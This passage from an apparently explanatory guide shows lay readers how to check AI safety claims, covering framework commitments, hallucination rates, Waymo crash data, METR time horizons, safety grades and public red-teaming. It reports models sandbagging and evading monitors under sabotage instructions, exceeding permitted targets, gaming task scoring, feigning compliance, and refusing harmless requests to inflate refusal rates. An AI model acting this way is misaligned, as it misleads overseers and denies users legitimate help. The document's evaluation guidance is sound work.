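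The accusation depends on what OpenAI promised, which was less than Forlini's news coverage suggests. Forlini describes a commitment to assign every new model a tier in each of the four categories. In the framework, OpenAI wrote that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and reviews the tiers when deciding whether to accept a risk. It also wrote that it publishes details of its assessments "in system cards or in other reporting", but it did not expressly commit to publishing each model's tier. OpenAI may have assigned tiers internally, and a careful checker would have to look through its other reports before concluding that it had published none.

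The Midas Project has a better argument in the law itself. If a company must publish the results of the assessments it made under its own framework, a rating under a different framework may not be enough, especially when the different framework leaves out one of the risks. A lay checker can establish that the tiers are missing from the cards, but the attorney general or a court would have to decide whether OpenAI broke the law.

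The comparison is also weak evidence about how dangerous Astra is. Publishing a tier would not have made the model safer, and OpenAI's framework did not list which safeguards go with which tier. But a published tier for loss of control would have helped readers. OpenAI's definition of Tier 2 includes being able to "reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in adversarial tests the model could deliberately underperform without detection, and that it sometimes evaded internal monitors when told to carry out sabotage. A lay reader cannot tell whether "sometimes" amounts to "reliably", but OpenAI could have made that judgment and published it. The card's change log, which runs to September 29, two weeks after the accusation, has no entry about tiers.

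### How companies keep and change their promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did the same kind of check as the Midas Project, but on 16 companies instead of one, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* The companies had made eight commitments to the US government in 2023 and 2024. The researchers broke these into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company pays people who report flaws, and gave a point wherever they found a company document showing that the answer was yes. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and Apple lowest at 13%.

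The lowest scores were for protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need in order to copy it. The average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. But a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence by the end of 2024. The companies had promised to protect the weights, not to publish how they did it, and they have good reason to keep some details from thieves. Some of the 11 also barely develop models. So the 17% measures what the public can confirm, and companies' actual security could be much better. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company has met it.

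Companies can also change their promises after making them. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through every available version of twelve developers' safety frameworks. For each material change, Zhu checked whether a reader would learn of it from the company's own account of the revision. The companies' accounts left out 30% of these changes entirely. The figure rises to 64% if it includes changes the accounts mentioned only vaguely.

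Three quarters of the changes Zhu traced weakened or removed a commitment. By the stricter measure, companies failed to disclose 70% of these, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. Carelessness alone would not easily explain this pattern. However, an AI model did most of the classification. Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually and spot-checked 45 of the rest, but no second person classified them independently. The review moved 46 changes from "silent" to "partially announced", so the 30% figure depends more on Zhu's judgment than the 64% figure.

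Zhu also found nine files that companies had replaced with different text at the same web address or under the same version number, so two people who downloaded the same framework a month apart could have different promises without knowing it. Readers can guard against this by saving a dated copy or finding one in the Internet Archive. Comparing versions is much easier with a redline, which marks every addition and deletion. Anthropic has published redlines for recent versions of its main framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It also lists the changes to a separate document that it wrote to comply with the law, but it has withdrawn the three earlier versions, so nobody can check the list against them.

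Readers can also count entries in a company's own public records, such as Anthropic's ledger of software flaws that its AI has found. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), so about 4% had been fixed. The count helps correct any claim that finding flaws has already made software safer, but it doesn't show that Anthropic broke a promise, because the maintainers have to do most of the fixing.

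### What happened when medicine tried this

Medical researchers have much more experience with this kind of check. Before a clinical trial starts, they enter it in a public registry and state which outcomes they will measure, so anyone can later compare the entry with the published results. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act (FDAAA), a 2007 US law, also requires the sponsors of many trials to post results on the website ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of finishing the main measurements.

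Researchers at the University of Oxford built a website, the FDAAA TrialsTracker, that uses ClinicalTrials.gov data to name every sponsor with overdue results. In *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) examined 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported 41% of them on time and 64% in total, leaving more than 1,500 with no results. Companies' odds of reporting on time were about three times those of universities and other non-commercial sponsors. Compliance had not improved since July 2018. The government could fine sponsors more than $10,000 a day, but had never done so at the time of the study.

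It is harder to check whether researchers reported the outcomes they had promised. This matters because a treatment that does nothing can still appear to work on some measures by chance. If researchers test 20 unrelated outcomes and each has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. Researchers who choose their main outcome after seeing the results can therefore often find something to report.

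For the COMPare project, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials published in five leading medical journals over six weeks. On average, the articles correctly reported 76% of the main outcomes that researchers had specified in advance and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added about five outcomes per trial without saying they were new. The team found problems that needed correcting in 58 of the trials and wrote to the journals about each one. The journals published 23 of the letters, with a median delay of 99 days. The *BMJ* published all the letters it received, while *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* published none. Editors at the *Annals of Internal Medicine* cautioned readers against relying on COMPare's assessments and argued that outcomes chosen in advance are sometimes poor.

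The editors had a point, since researchers may have good reasons to change an outcome. But COMPare objected to changes that researchers hadn't declared in their articles, and readers can't judge reasons they haven't been given. Similarly, a company may be right to drop an outdated commitment from its safety framework, but it should say so.

AI companies have no equivalent of a trial registry for most safety tests. A company that publishes ten good results seldom has to show that it planned those ten tests and no others. Readers can partly make up for this by comparing successive system cards and asking about any test that has disappeared. In the Astra card, for example, OpenAI said it had dropped two tests of resistance to malicious instructions hidden in outside content because recent models were scoring close to the maximum on them. Lay readers still have to take that reason on trust.

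Medicine's experience also helps in judging which reforms would work. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* identifies specification, enforcement and impact gaps in disclosure rules. The paper is about training data, but the same gaps appear here. OpenAI's framework never states that the company will publish the tiers, a specification gap that more precise wording would have closed. Precise wording would not close the enforcement gap, since trial sponsors missed a precise legal deadline thousands of times without paying a fine. COMPare ran into the impact gap when it gave editors specific evidence of misreporting and they did not publish most of its letters.

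### Whether companies will promise less

If companies can be fined for breaking their promises, they have a reason to promise less. Gallagher argues that Anthropic has already done so. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company published a separate framework to satisfy the law, much less detailed than its Responsible Scaling Policy, which stayed voluntary. The new framework defined tiers of risk but attached no binding safeguards to them. In February 2026 Anthropic also dropped the voluntary policy's central commitment, to pause development if it could not meet its own safety standards.

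Strict promises can also distort the evidence. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because acknowledging those capabilities could have forced a costly slowdown. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments as a result. But a layperson who found that the company had kept such a promise couldn't see that pressure.

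A reader with both versions of a company's framework can still see that a commitment has been removed. Zhu's figures suggest that companies often don't tell readers about these removals. The California and New York laws require a company to justify changes to its framework, but not to list them. Zhu proposes requiring the list as well, which would take a company very little work because it already has both texts.

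A list would not stop companies from writing weak frameworks. Legislators could prevent some of that by deciding what companies must disclose, as Congress did for trial results. Dean Ball, a policy analyst whose view Gallagher describes, considers it an advantage that SB 53 does not prescribe standards, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to choose the right ones. That is a good argument against writing dangerous-capability thresholds into law, but a much weaker one against requiring every large developer to publish, on the day it releases a model, the risk level it assigned in each category and the tests it relied on.

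## Safety scores, rates and grades

Even when a company publishes every result it promised, readers have to work out what the numbers mean. A score or grade is usually the easiest part of a safety claim to read, and often the only part that reaches the news. To interpret it, readers need to know who counted what, out of how many, and what the result was compared with.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of that model, gives a typical example. After its models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. That is encouraging, but the test covers only one kind of misbehavior, and OpenAI built it itself. The 48% figure is for Sol without the safeguards that OpenAI adds to its public products, so customers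 would probably have seen the behavior less often. Astra's result is stronger evidence if the test included many attempts, because a model that misbehaves 6% of the time still has about a 5% chance of getting through 50 attempts without a failure.

### What a 59% hallucination rate means

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, reports a "hallucination rate" of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). This figure is not the percentage of the model's answers that are false, though many readers would interpret it that way.

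Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions about subjects such as law, health and business. It sorts the responses into correct, partly correct, incorrect and not attempted. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the firm's page documenting the test, defines the hallucination rate as the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of all responses except the correct ones.

An imaginary model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 59%. This means it gives wrong answers to 236 of the other 400 questions (59%), or about 24% of all the questions. It declines to answer the remaining 164 or gets them partly right. The table compares it with three other imaginary models.

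| Imaginary model | Right, out of 1,000 | Not right | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 600 | 400 | 59% | 236 |
| Knows more, guesses as readily | 800 | 200 | 59% | 118 |
| Knows little, guesses less readily | 200 | 800 | 35% | 280 |
| Declines every question | 0 | 1,000 | 0% | 0 |

The model with little knowledge has a much better rate than the first model but gives more wrong answers, and the model with a perfect rate is useless.

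The same thing happens with real models. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, and answers 79% of the questions correctly, so it must get about 12% wrong. That is 12 of the 21 questions in every hundred that it doesn't get right, so its hallucination rate is roughly 57%, almost as bad as Astra's. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates, 8%.

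The rate is a reasonable measure of a model's tendency to guess when it doesn't know, which is what the firm says it measures. That tendency matters to anyone deciding how far to trust a confident answer to an obscure question. The rate isn't a valid measure of how often a chatbot misleads people in ordinary use, because most people's questions are easier than the ones in the test. In October 2026 the firm made the test even harder by removing questions that had become too easy to show differences between models.

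That change also makes it risky to compare rates from different dates. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) put the rate for GPT-6 Astra at 51%. The rate for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra is 59%, but the two models answered different sets of questions, so the increase may not mean that the newer model is worse.

OpenAI publishes its own "hallucination rate", which was 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Both companies could be right about the same model, because they ran different tests under the same label. But outsiders can examine the other firm's figure much more easily. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI's figure changed from 4.2% to 2% and back again within about a day of the launch. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimates. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the system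 card gave "barely any details" about the test and left out even the number of questions.

Results can also depend heavily on the tools a model is given. The foundation that runs ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, scored GPT-6 Astra at 99.9% with a particularly powerful set of tools and at 63% with the standard set. OpenAI's announcement gives the higher figure.

Artificial Analysis doesn't build the models it ranks, but it works with companies that do. In November it launched a test with Google DeepMind. It publishes some of its hallucination questions and keeps others private. Across 86 models, scores on the two sets differed by an average of 0.2 points, so the models probably haven't just memorized the public questions.

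### Waymo's 82%

Outsiders can check much more of a claim by the robotaxi company Waymo. Waymo reports that through June 2026 its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Over 271.3 million miles without a human driver, its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. That is about 182 crashes instead of 1,023.

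The Waymo count includes every crash with a reported injury, whoever was at fault. It comes from reports that companies must send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. For human drivers, Waymo starts with police records of passenger-car crashes in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways. It then raises the count to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most, since crashes are more common in dense areas.

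Waymo publishes the identification number of every crash report it used and the category it put each crash in. A journalist can look up a sample of these in NHTSA's public database, or search the database for Waymo injury crashes missing from the company's list. Outsiders can't check the mileage this way, because companies don't have to report it, but only a very large error would matter. If Waymo had driven 10% fewer miles than it says, the reduction would still be about 80%. Dropping the correction for unreported crashes matters more, but would still leave a 74% reduction.

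The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by car insurers, has done its own calculation with a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports that companies had filed from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They compared the crashes that met this test with crashes involving human drivers in police records, without raising the human count to allow for unreported crashes.

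| | Waymo | IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | About 50 million |
| Waymo crashes counted | All with a reported injury | Injury crashes a person would probably have reported |
| Human crashes counted | Police records, raised for unreported crashes and weighted by where Waymo drives | Police records for the whole urban area |
| Waymo's rate per million miles | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Human rate per million miles | 3.77 | 1.49 |
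| Reduction | 82% | 81% |

The two reductions are almost identical, although the rates behind them differ. Human drivers' crashes are reported less completely than Waymo's, so Waymo raised the human count to compensate, while the IIHS researchers lowered Waymo's count instead. Combining Waymo's rate for its cars with the IIHS rate for humans would give a reduction of only 55%, which would be meaningless because the two rates count crashes differently.

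The choice of which human drivers to compare with matters most in San Francisco. Waymo's figure for human drivers there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the institute's is 1.27. Much of the gap probably exists because Waymo gives more weight to the busiest streets, while the institute counted the whole urban area. Waymo's approach seems fairer to a taxi service that works mostly downtown, but it depends on a statistical model that few journalists could evaluate.

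The agreement is good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less, with some reservations. The institute's 81% comes from only 14 Waymo injury crashes, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 89%. The institute had to use Waymo's own mileage figures, and nearly all of the crash descriptions contained redactions. Almost half of the Waymo cars in the crashes it studied were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. That part of the reduction in injuries is a real benefit, but it doesn't come from better driving.

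Gizmodo's *Maybe we should pump the brakes* objects that much of the data comes from Waymo and that Waymo employees co-wrote much of the research. In The Argument's reply, *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, the journalist Timothy Lee agrees that outsiders should do more of the analysis but cannot think of any obvious crash data that Waymo is withholding. The objection would be much stronger against Waymo's competitors. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counted 89 Waymo crashes serious enough to report, 50 for Cruise and 10 for Zoox. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so nobody can tell which company's cars crash most often per mile.

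A well-supported figure can't support every claim people make with it. Waymo says its cars are "more than 10 times safer than the average human driver", according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026). That is true of crashes with serious injuries or deaths, of which Waymo had about three where human drivers would have had 58. But for all injury crashes, the human rate of 3.77 is less than six times Waymo's 0.67. The comparison also leaves out freeways and includes drunk and distracted human drivers. Waymo says the data aren't meant to establish that its cars are "safe enough", which it decides by other means before release.

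### Time horizons and attack success rates

Nobody has a comparable record of harm per million uses for chatbots, so people who want to follow AI risk mostly rely on tests. One of the most widely quoted results is the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI systems can do. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR times people doing a set of tasks and has each model try each task about eight times. METR then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time the task takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

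Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours as of October 2026. This means that the model would succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours. It doesn't mean that the model works for 12 hours, or that people can leave it alone that long. Failing half the time would be unacceptable in most jobs, and METR also calculates a stricter horizon based on 80% success.

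METR first reported about 14.5 hours for this model and lowered the figure after finding a mistake in its curve fitting. It has no horizon for several newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so a reader who quotes the 12-hour figure as the state of the art will understate what AI can do. The main criticism is that the horizon overstates what models can do. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate because models had satisfied the scoring without doing the task properly. The horizon also measures only ability, and whether a more able model is more dangerous depends on its safeguards and on what people use it for.

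Attack success rates measure safeguards directly. Researchers attack a model with prompts designed to get harmful answers and report the share of attacks that work. There is no single current rate, because each team chooses its own attacks, number of attempts and definition of success. If an attack works 2% of the time, a team that counts every attempt will report 2%, while a team that tries each harmful request 100 times and counts the request as a success if any attempt works will report about 87%.

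Vishwarupe and colleagues cite research by Chouldechova and others which found that such choices, rather than the quality of the attacks, often explain the differences between published rates. They also cite work by Panfilov and others on "strategic dishonesty", in which a model appears to comply with a harmful request but gives a wrong or useless answer. These answers fooled every output-based monitor the researchers tested, so a scoring program could record a successful attack when the attacker had gained nothing. A lay checker can compare two rates that the same team measured with the same method, but should ignore most comparisons between companies that tested themselves.

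### Grading whole companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for much stricter control of AI, gives companies letter grades in its AI Safety Index. A panel of outside experts grades each company in six areas, using evidence on dozens of indicators. Some of that evidence comes from a questionnaire that companies may decline to answer. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five companies got grades in the D range.

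A letter grade is easy to read, but nobody can recompute a C+ the way they can recompute Waymo's 82%, because it records a panel's judgment, not a share of a total. The overall grade can also hide low grades in particular areas. No company got better than a D in what the institute calls existential safety, meaning preparation for AI that could threaten humanity's survival. Readers who don't share the institute's view of that risk may weigh the areas quite differently, so the grades for each area are more useful than the average.

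For the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which began at Stanford, researchers check whether each developer discloses 100 specific pieces of information and give a point for each one disclosed. The average score in 2025 was 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, no major developer adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data, which readers need to know to interpret almost any test score.

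The average had been 58 in 2024, but the researchers changed some of the questions and added companies to the index. Vishwarupe and colleagues put the drop at nine points for a weighted average of flagship developers, so a large part of the 18-point fall may come from these changes. A more basic limitation is that the index measures disclosure, so a company that openly described careless safety work could score higher than a careful one that said little.

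### Restaurants, cars and surgeons

Grades also change how the people who receive them behave, and other fields have decades of evidence about this. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display the letter grade from their latest hygiene inspection. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose and that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20% compared with the rest of California. For years this was a standard example of a public grade that worked.

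In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader reanalyzed the case with more hospital records and separate data on reported illnesses. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California shortly before grading began, so illness would have fallen afterwards anyway. It also fell in neighboring counties that had not changed their grading. The original study had used the wrong comparison group. The reanalysis removes the main evidence that grades affect health, though it doesn't prove that they have no effect. The higher inspection scores don't settle the question, because a lenient inspector who turns an 89 into a 90 raises the average just as a cleaner kitchen does.

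Car crash ratings have a better record. The IIHS has found that drivers of cars with its top rating in an older frontal crash test are 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars with its lowest rating. But some manufacturers have strengthened only the side of the car that was tested. In 2012 the institute introduced a test in which only the outer quarter of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits a barrier. Four years later it ran the same test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs with top ratings for the driver's side, and only one did well enough to earn a top rating there too. The institute responded by rating the passenger side as well.

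Publishing surgeons' death rates may have harmed patients. New York and Pennsylvania began publishing them for heart bypass operations in the early 1990s, and New York's death rate fell by 41% in three years, even after adjusting for how sick the patients were. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly heart attack patients in the two states, including those who never had an operation, with those in the rest of the country. It found that hospitals and surgeons had shifted operations toward healthier patients. Patients and hospitals were better matched than before, but overall costs rose and health outcomes got worse, especially for the sickest.

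The official death rates could not have shown this, because they included only patients who had surgery, not those whom every surgeon turned away. The states adjusted the rates for how ill patients were, but a surgeon who examines a patient knows things that don't appear on a form.

### When a grade improves only the grade

A grade can improve safety if the easiest way to raise it is to make the product safer. Car manufacturers had to build a stronger car, at least on one side, to pass the crash test, but surgeons could improve their figures just by declining an operation. People often summarize this problem as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The car ratings show that this is too pessimistic.

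The easiest way to raise a refusal rate is to make the model refuse more of everything. A company could raise its 94% by having the model turn away nurses who ask about overdoses, much as surgeons turned away the sickest patients. A reader who sees a refusal rate can also look for the rate at which the model refuses harmless requests from the same fields. If the company doesn't publish that second rate, its model may have become less useful without becoming any safer.

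Hallucination scores have the same problem. Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that tests which reward right answers without penalizing wrong ones have encouraged companies to build models that guess. A company that aimed only for a low hallucination rate could instead build a model that hardly answers anything. The net score, which rewards right answers and penalizes wrong ones, is harder to exploit because a model gains nothing by declining a question it could have answered correctly.

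A pass mark tempts developers to aim for a score that just meets it, so xAI's 49% on a test with a 50% limit is worth checking closely. Regulators who attach legal duties to a score should expect many results just within the limit. They can make the test harder to game by keeping some questions secret and changing it from time to time, though each change makes results harder to compare from year to year.

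None of these precautions replaces measuring the harm itself. Researchers discovered the effects of the surgeons' grades because Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, had records of patients who never had surgery. Hospital records also showed the weakness of the restaurant study. For chatbots, the equivalent measure would be the number of seriously harmful answers per million conversations, including kinds of conversations that no tester thought of. Only the companies have the conversations, and they have not yet published such a count in a form that outsiders can check.

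## Testing an AI product yourself

Anyone with an account can start new conversations with a chatbot and count the harmful answers, though outsiders can't count those in other people's conversations. This check needs no help from the company, and of the four typical safety claims, it suits the refusal claim best. How much it proves depends on exactly what the company claimed, how many times the tester tried and which prompts they chose.

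### What failures and clean runs prove

If a company says its chatbot never does something, a single failure that other people can reproduce refutes the claim, though no number of successes can prove it. To check a claimed rate, a tester has to count failures across many requests. A chatbot that refuses 94% of harmful requests will fail about three times in 50 on average, and fewer than one in a thousand 50-request tests will produce ten or more failures. Ten failures in 50 comparable requests are therefore good evidence against the claim.

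If a tester tries a product n times independently and sees no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of operations with no deaths. If each try fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n tries is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that would still produce no failures one time in twenty. When n is more than 30, the answer is very close to 3/n.

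After 1,000 tries without a failure, the failure rate could still be 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. To bring the limit down to one in 10,000, a tester would need 30,000 clean tries, or 500 hours at a minute each. Small samples prove very little. For example, Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb because of damage to a major blood vessel. The true rate of such harm could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the series.

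The rule assumes that the tries are independent and resemble real use. Asking one question 1,000 times gives good evidence only about that question. Similarly, if all 1,000 questions are polite and in English, the chatbot's failure rate with distressed users or people who write in Khmer could still be far above 0.3%.

### Public red-teaming

Testers can get more tries, and more varied ones, by recruiting the public. At DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, 2,244 people spent two and a half days in August 2023 trying to make eight language models misbehave. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI among the developers. The participants held over 17,000 conversations on 21 topics, according to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024).

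Contestants submitted 2,702 attempts for judging, ITPro Today reported. Judges accepted 76% of the submissions on faulty math and 45% of those on legal misinformation, but only 20% of the attempts to get a chatbot to excuse human rights violations. These percentages don't measure how often the chatbots failed, because contestants chose which attempts to submit. The published data also didn't identify the developers, some of whom had supplied research models with little safety training.

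Tricks that hackers already knew mostly failed. One failed in all 580 tries, which by the rule of three puts its success rate below about 0.5%, at least for those models and contestants. Questions that contained a false assumption worked much better. When a contestant asked how Qatar's position as the world's biggest iron producer affected its economy, the chatbot described the country's "large reserves of high-quality iron ore", although Qatar produces little iron. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that helped organize the event, concluded that companies and regulators should perhaps worry less about elaborate attacks and more about chatbots that confirm users' misconceptions.

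Humane Intelligence then worked with IMDA, Singapore's digital regulator, on an exercise about stereotypes in nine Asian countries. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes how 54 specialists in fields such as linguistics and sociology, and later 308 online volunteers, tested four models in English and regional languages. The specialists posed as ordinary users, not attackers, and 86% of the model failures that judges accepted from them took only one message. Most bias testing focuses on North America and Western Europe, so local testers could find problems that AI specialists there would probably have missed. For example, when a tester asked in Hindi where a neighbor who cooked smelly food came from, a model named an Indian state.

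The judges rejected about four in ten of the failures testers reported. Some disputes were over what counts as a harmful stereotype, but other rejected reports came from badly designed prompts. If a tester asks which of two groups commits more crime and insists on an answer, the model may name the group the tester mentioned first. The tester can check this by asking again with the order reversed.

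In 2026 IMDA brought together more than 80 people from 14 countries to try to extract protected data from simulated apps. *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), IMDA's first observations from the event, notes that an app might protect its data in one conversation and reveal it in the next, given the same prompt, so a single try is weak evidence even about that prompt. An IMDA official said in GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* that safeguards that seem robust in English can fail when users switch languages.

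In a 2024 pilot, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology compared public red-teaming of AI apps with running a short script of fixed prompts through the apps and having people use them normally. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled in the online red-teaming round, which was open to any adult living in the United States. Participants tried to make the apps reveal TV spoilers, suggest meals that broke a user's diet or invent travel facts. These harmless tasks stood in for more serious risks, such as leaking private information.

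The table uses the example results that NIST (2025) published for one app per task. Each figure is the average score, from 0 to 10, on the five questions that NIST's annotators answered for all three kinds of test. A higher score means more risk.

| Task | Fixed script | Deliberate attacks | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a trip | 0.7 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| TV without spoilers | 2.3 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
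| Planning a meal | 6.3 | 3.4 | 2.8 |

The script made the travel app look safer than it was in ordinary use and made the meal planner look much riskier. Each script had only three to eight prompts, so a few unusual answers could change the score a lot. Annotators also could not tell whether an app had broken its rules in 111 of 741 judgments, even though the rules were about things like spoilers and recipes.

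Much of the follow-up to these events has been more testing. The organizers of the DEF CON contest released its conversations for other researchers to use, and IMDA planned to turn its data into automated tests. NIST has since helped analyze a larger public competition against 13 leading models.

Results may also go unpublished. Some of the highest scorers in NIST's online round went on to a two-day exercise at a security conference in October 2024, where participants found 139 ways around the safeguards of several AI systems. NIST never published the report on the exercise, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. NIST declined to comment, but a participant confirmed in *unofficial publication* (2025)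 that the report had not appeared. Volunteers who want their findings made public can ask beforehand who will own the results.

Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) observed three public events and conducted 26 interviews for *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*. They make the more basic objection that the public gets to test only systems that companies have already built, with no say in how they are designed. This seriously limits anyone who wants to influence AI development, but it matters less for checking a safety claim, which is usually about the finished product.

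### Tests by journalists and campaigners

Journalists can judge answers about the news better than most AI specialists can. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters put news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and score about 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing and context. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. After a smaller BBC test earlier that year, OpenAI replied that ChatGPT helps people discover quality content through summaries, quotes and clear links, but it didn't dispute the error rate. Broadcasters compete with chatbots for audiences, so they have a reason to score harshly, but a reader can compare a disputed answer with the original news story.

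NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and sells its data to AI developers, tested ten chatbots in August 2025 with ten false claims from the news. It presented each claim as a neutral question, as a leading question and as a request from someone trying to spread it. The chatbots repeated the false claims 35% of the time on average, up from 18% a year earlier. But each chatbot got only 30 prompts, so the difference between Claude, which failed on three, and Gemini, which failed on five, could easily be chance. Perplexity failed on 14, which is probably a real difference from Claude.

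The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns for stricter rules for technology companies, tested ChatGPT for *Fake Friend* (2025) by having researchers pose as 13-year-olds asking about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. The researchers also sent the model 60 prompts repeatedly and judged 53% of the 1,200 responses harmful. OpenAI replied that it was still working on how the chatbot recognizes and responds to sensitive situations. With so many responses, the 53% is fairly precise for those 60 prompts, but the campaign group wrote the prompts itself, so the figure doesn't show how often real teenagers get harmful answers. It also doesn't describe today's ChatGPT, because OpenAI has replaced the model the researchers tested.

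### Twitter's cropping and the Apple Card

In September 2020, Twitter users noticed that the site's software for cropping photo previews seemed to favor white faces over Black ones. They posted tall images with a white face at one end and a Black face at the other, then swapped the faces and posted them again. Twitter said it had found no racial or gender bias when it tested the software before release, but that the examples showed it needed to do more analysis. Three Twitter researchers, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, described a larger test in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021). The company reported a 4% departure from equal treatment in favor of white people and an 8% departure in favor of women. In May 2021 it began showing most photos uncropped on phones. The users were right about the bias, although it was much weaker than the most widely shared examples suggested.

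A similar alarm about the Apple Card turned out differently. In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson tweeted that the card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. Other couples reported similar gaps, and many people concluded that the bank's algorithm discriminated against women. New York's financial regulator examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state and found no unlawful discrimination (*Report on Apple Card Investigation*, 2021). Men and women with similar credit histories were treated similarly, but spouses who share their money often have different credit histories. The regulator did criticize the bank for poor customer service and a lack of transparency.

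The Twitter users could move the faces and keep everything else the same, and anyone could repeat the experiment in a minute, but Hansson could not apply again as a woman with his own credit history. His complaint was a good reason to investigate, but only an official with access to the bank's records could find out whether sex explained the difference. Even that inquiry tested only whether the bank had broken the law, not whether credit histories are a fair basis for lending.

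### How to run a sound test

Suppose a company claims that its health chatbot always tells people with symptoms of a heart attack to call an ambulance. A group of volunteers could test this as follows:

1. They write down the company's exact claim, the date it was made and what result would count against it.
2. Before starting, they write 40 descriptions of symptoms, including vague ones and some in other languages, and agree on a scoring rule. They add some descriptions of ordinary heartburn to see whether the chatbot sends everyone to the hospital. A doctor should check all of them.
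3. They enter each description five times, in a new conversation each time, with any memory feature turned off.
4. They save every full conversation, with the date, the settings and the model's exact name and version.
5. Two people score the answers separately and report how often they disagreed.
6. They send the company the prompts and answers, give it a deadline to reply, and then publish everything, including the answers that were fine.

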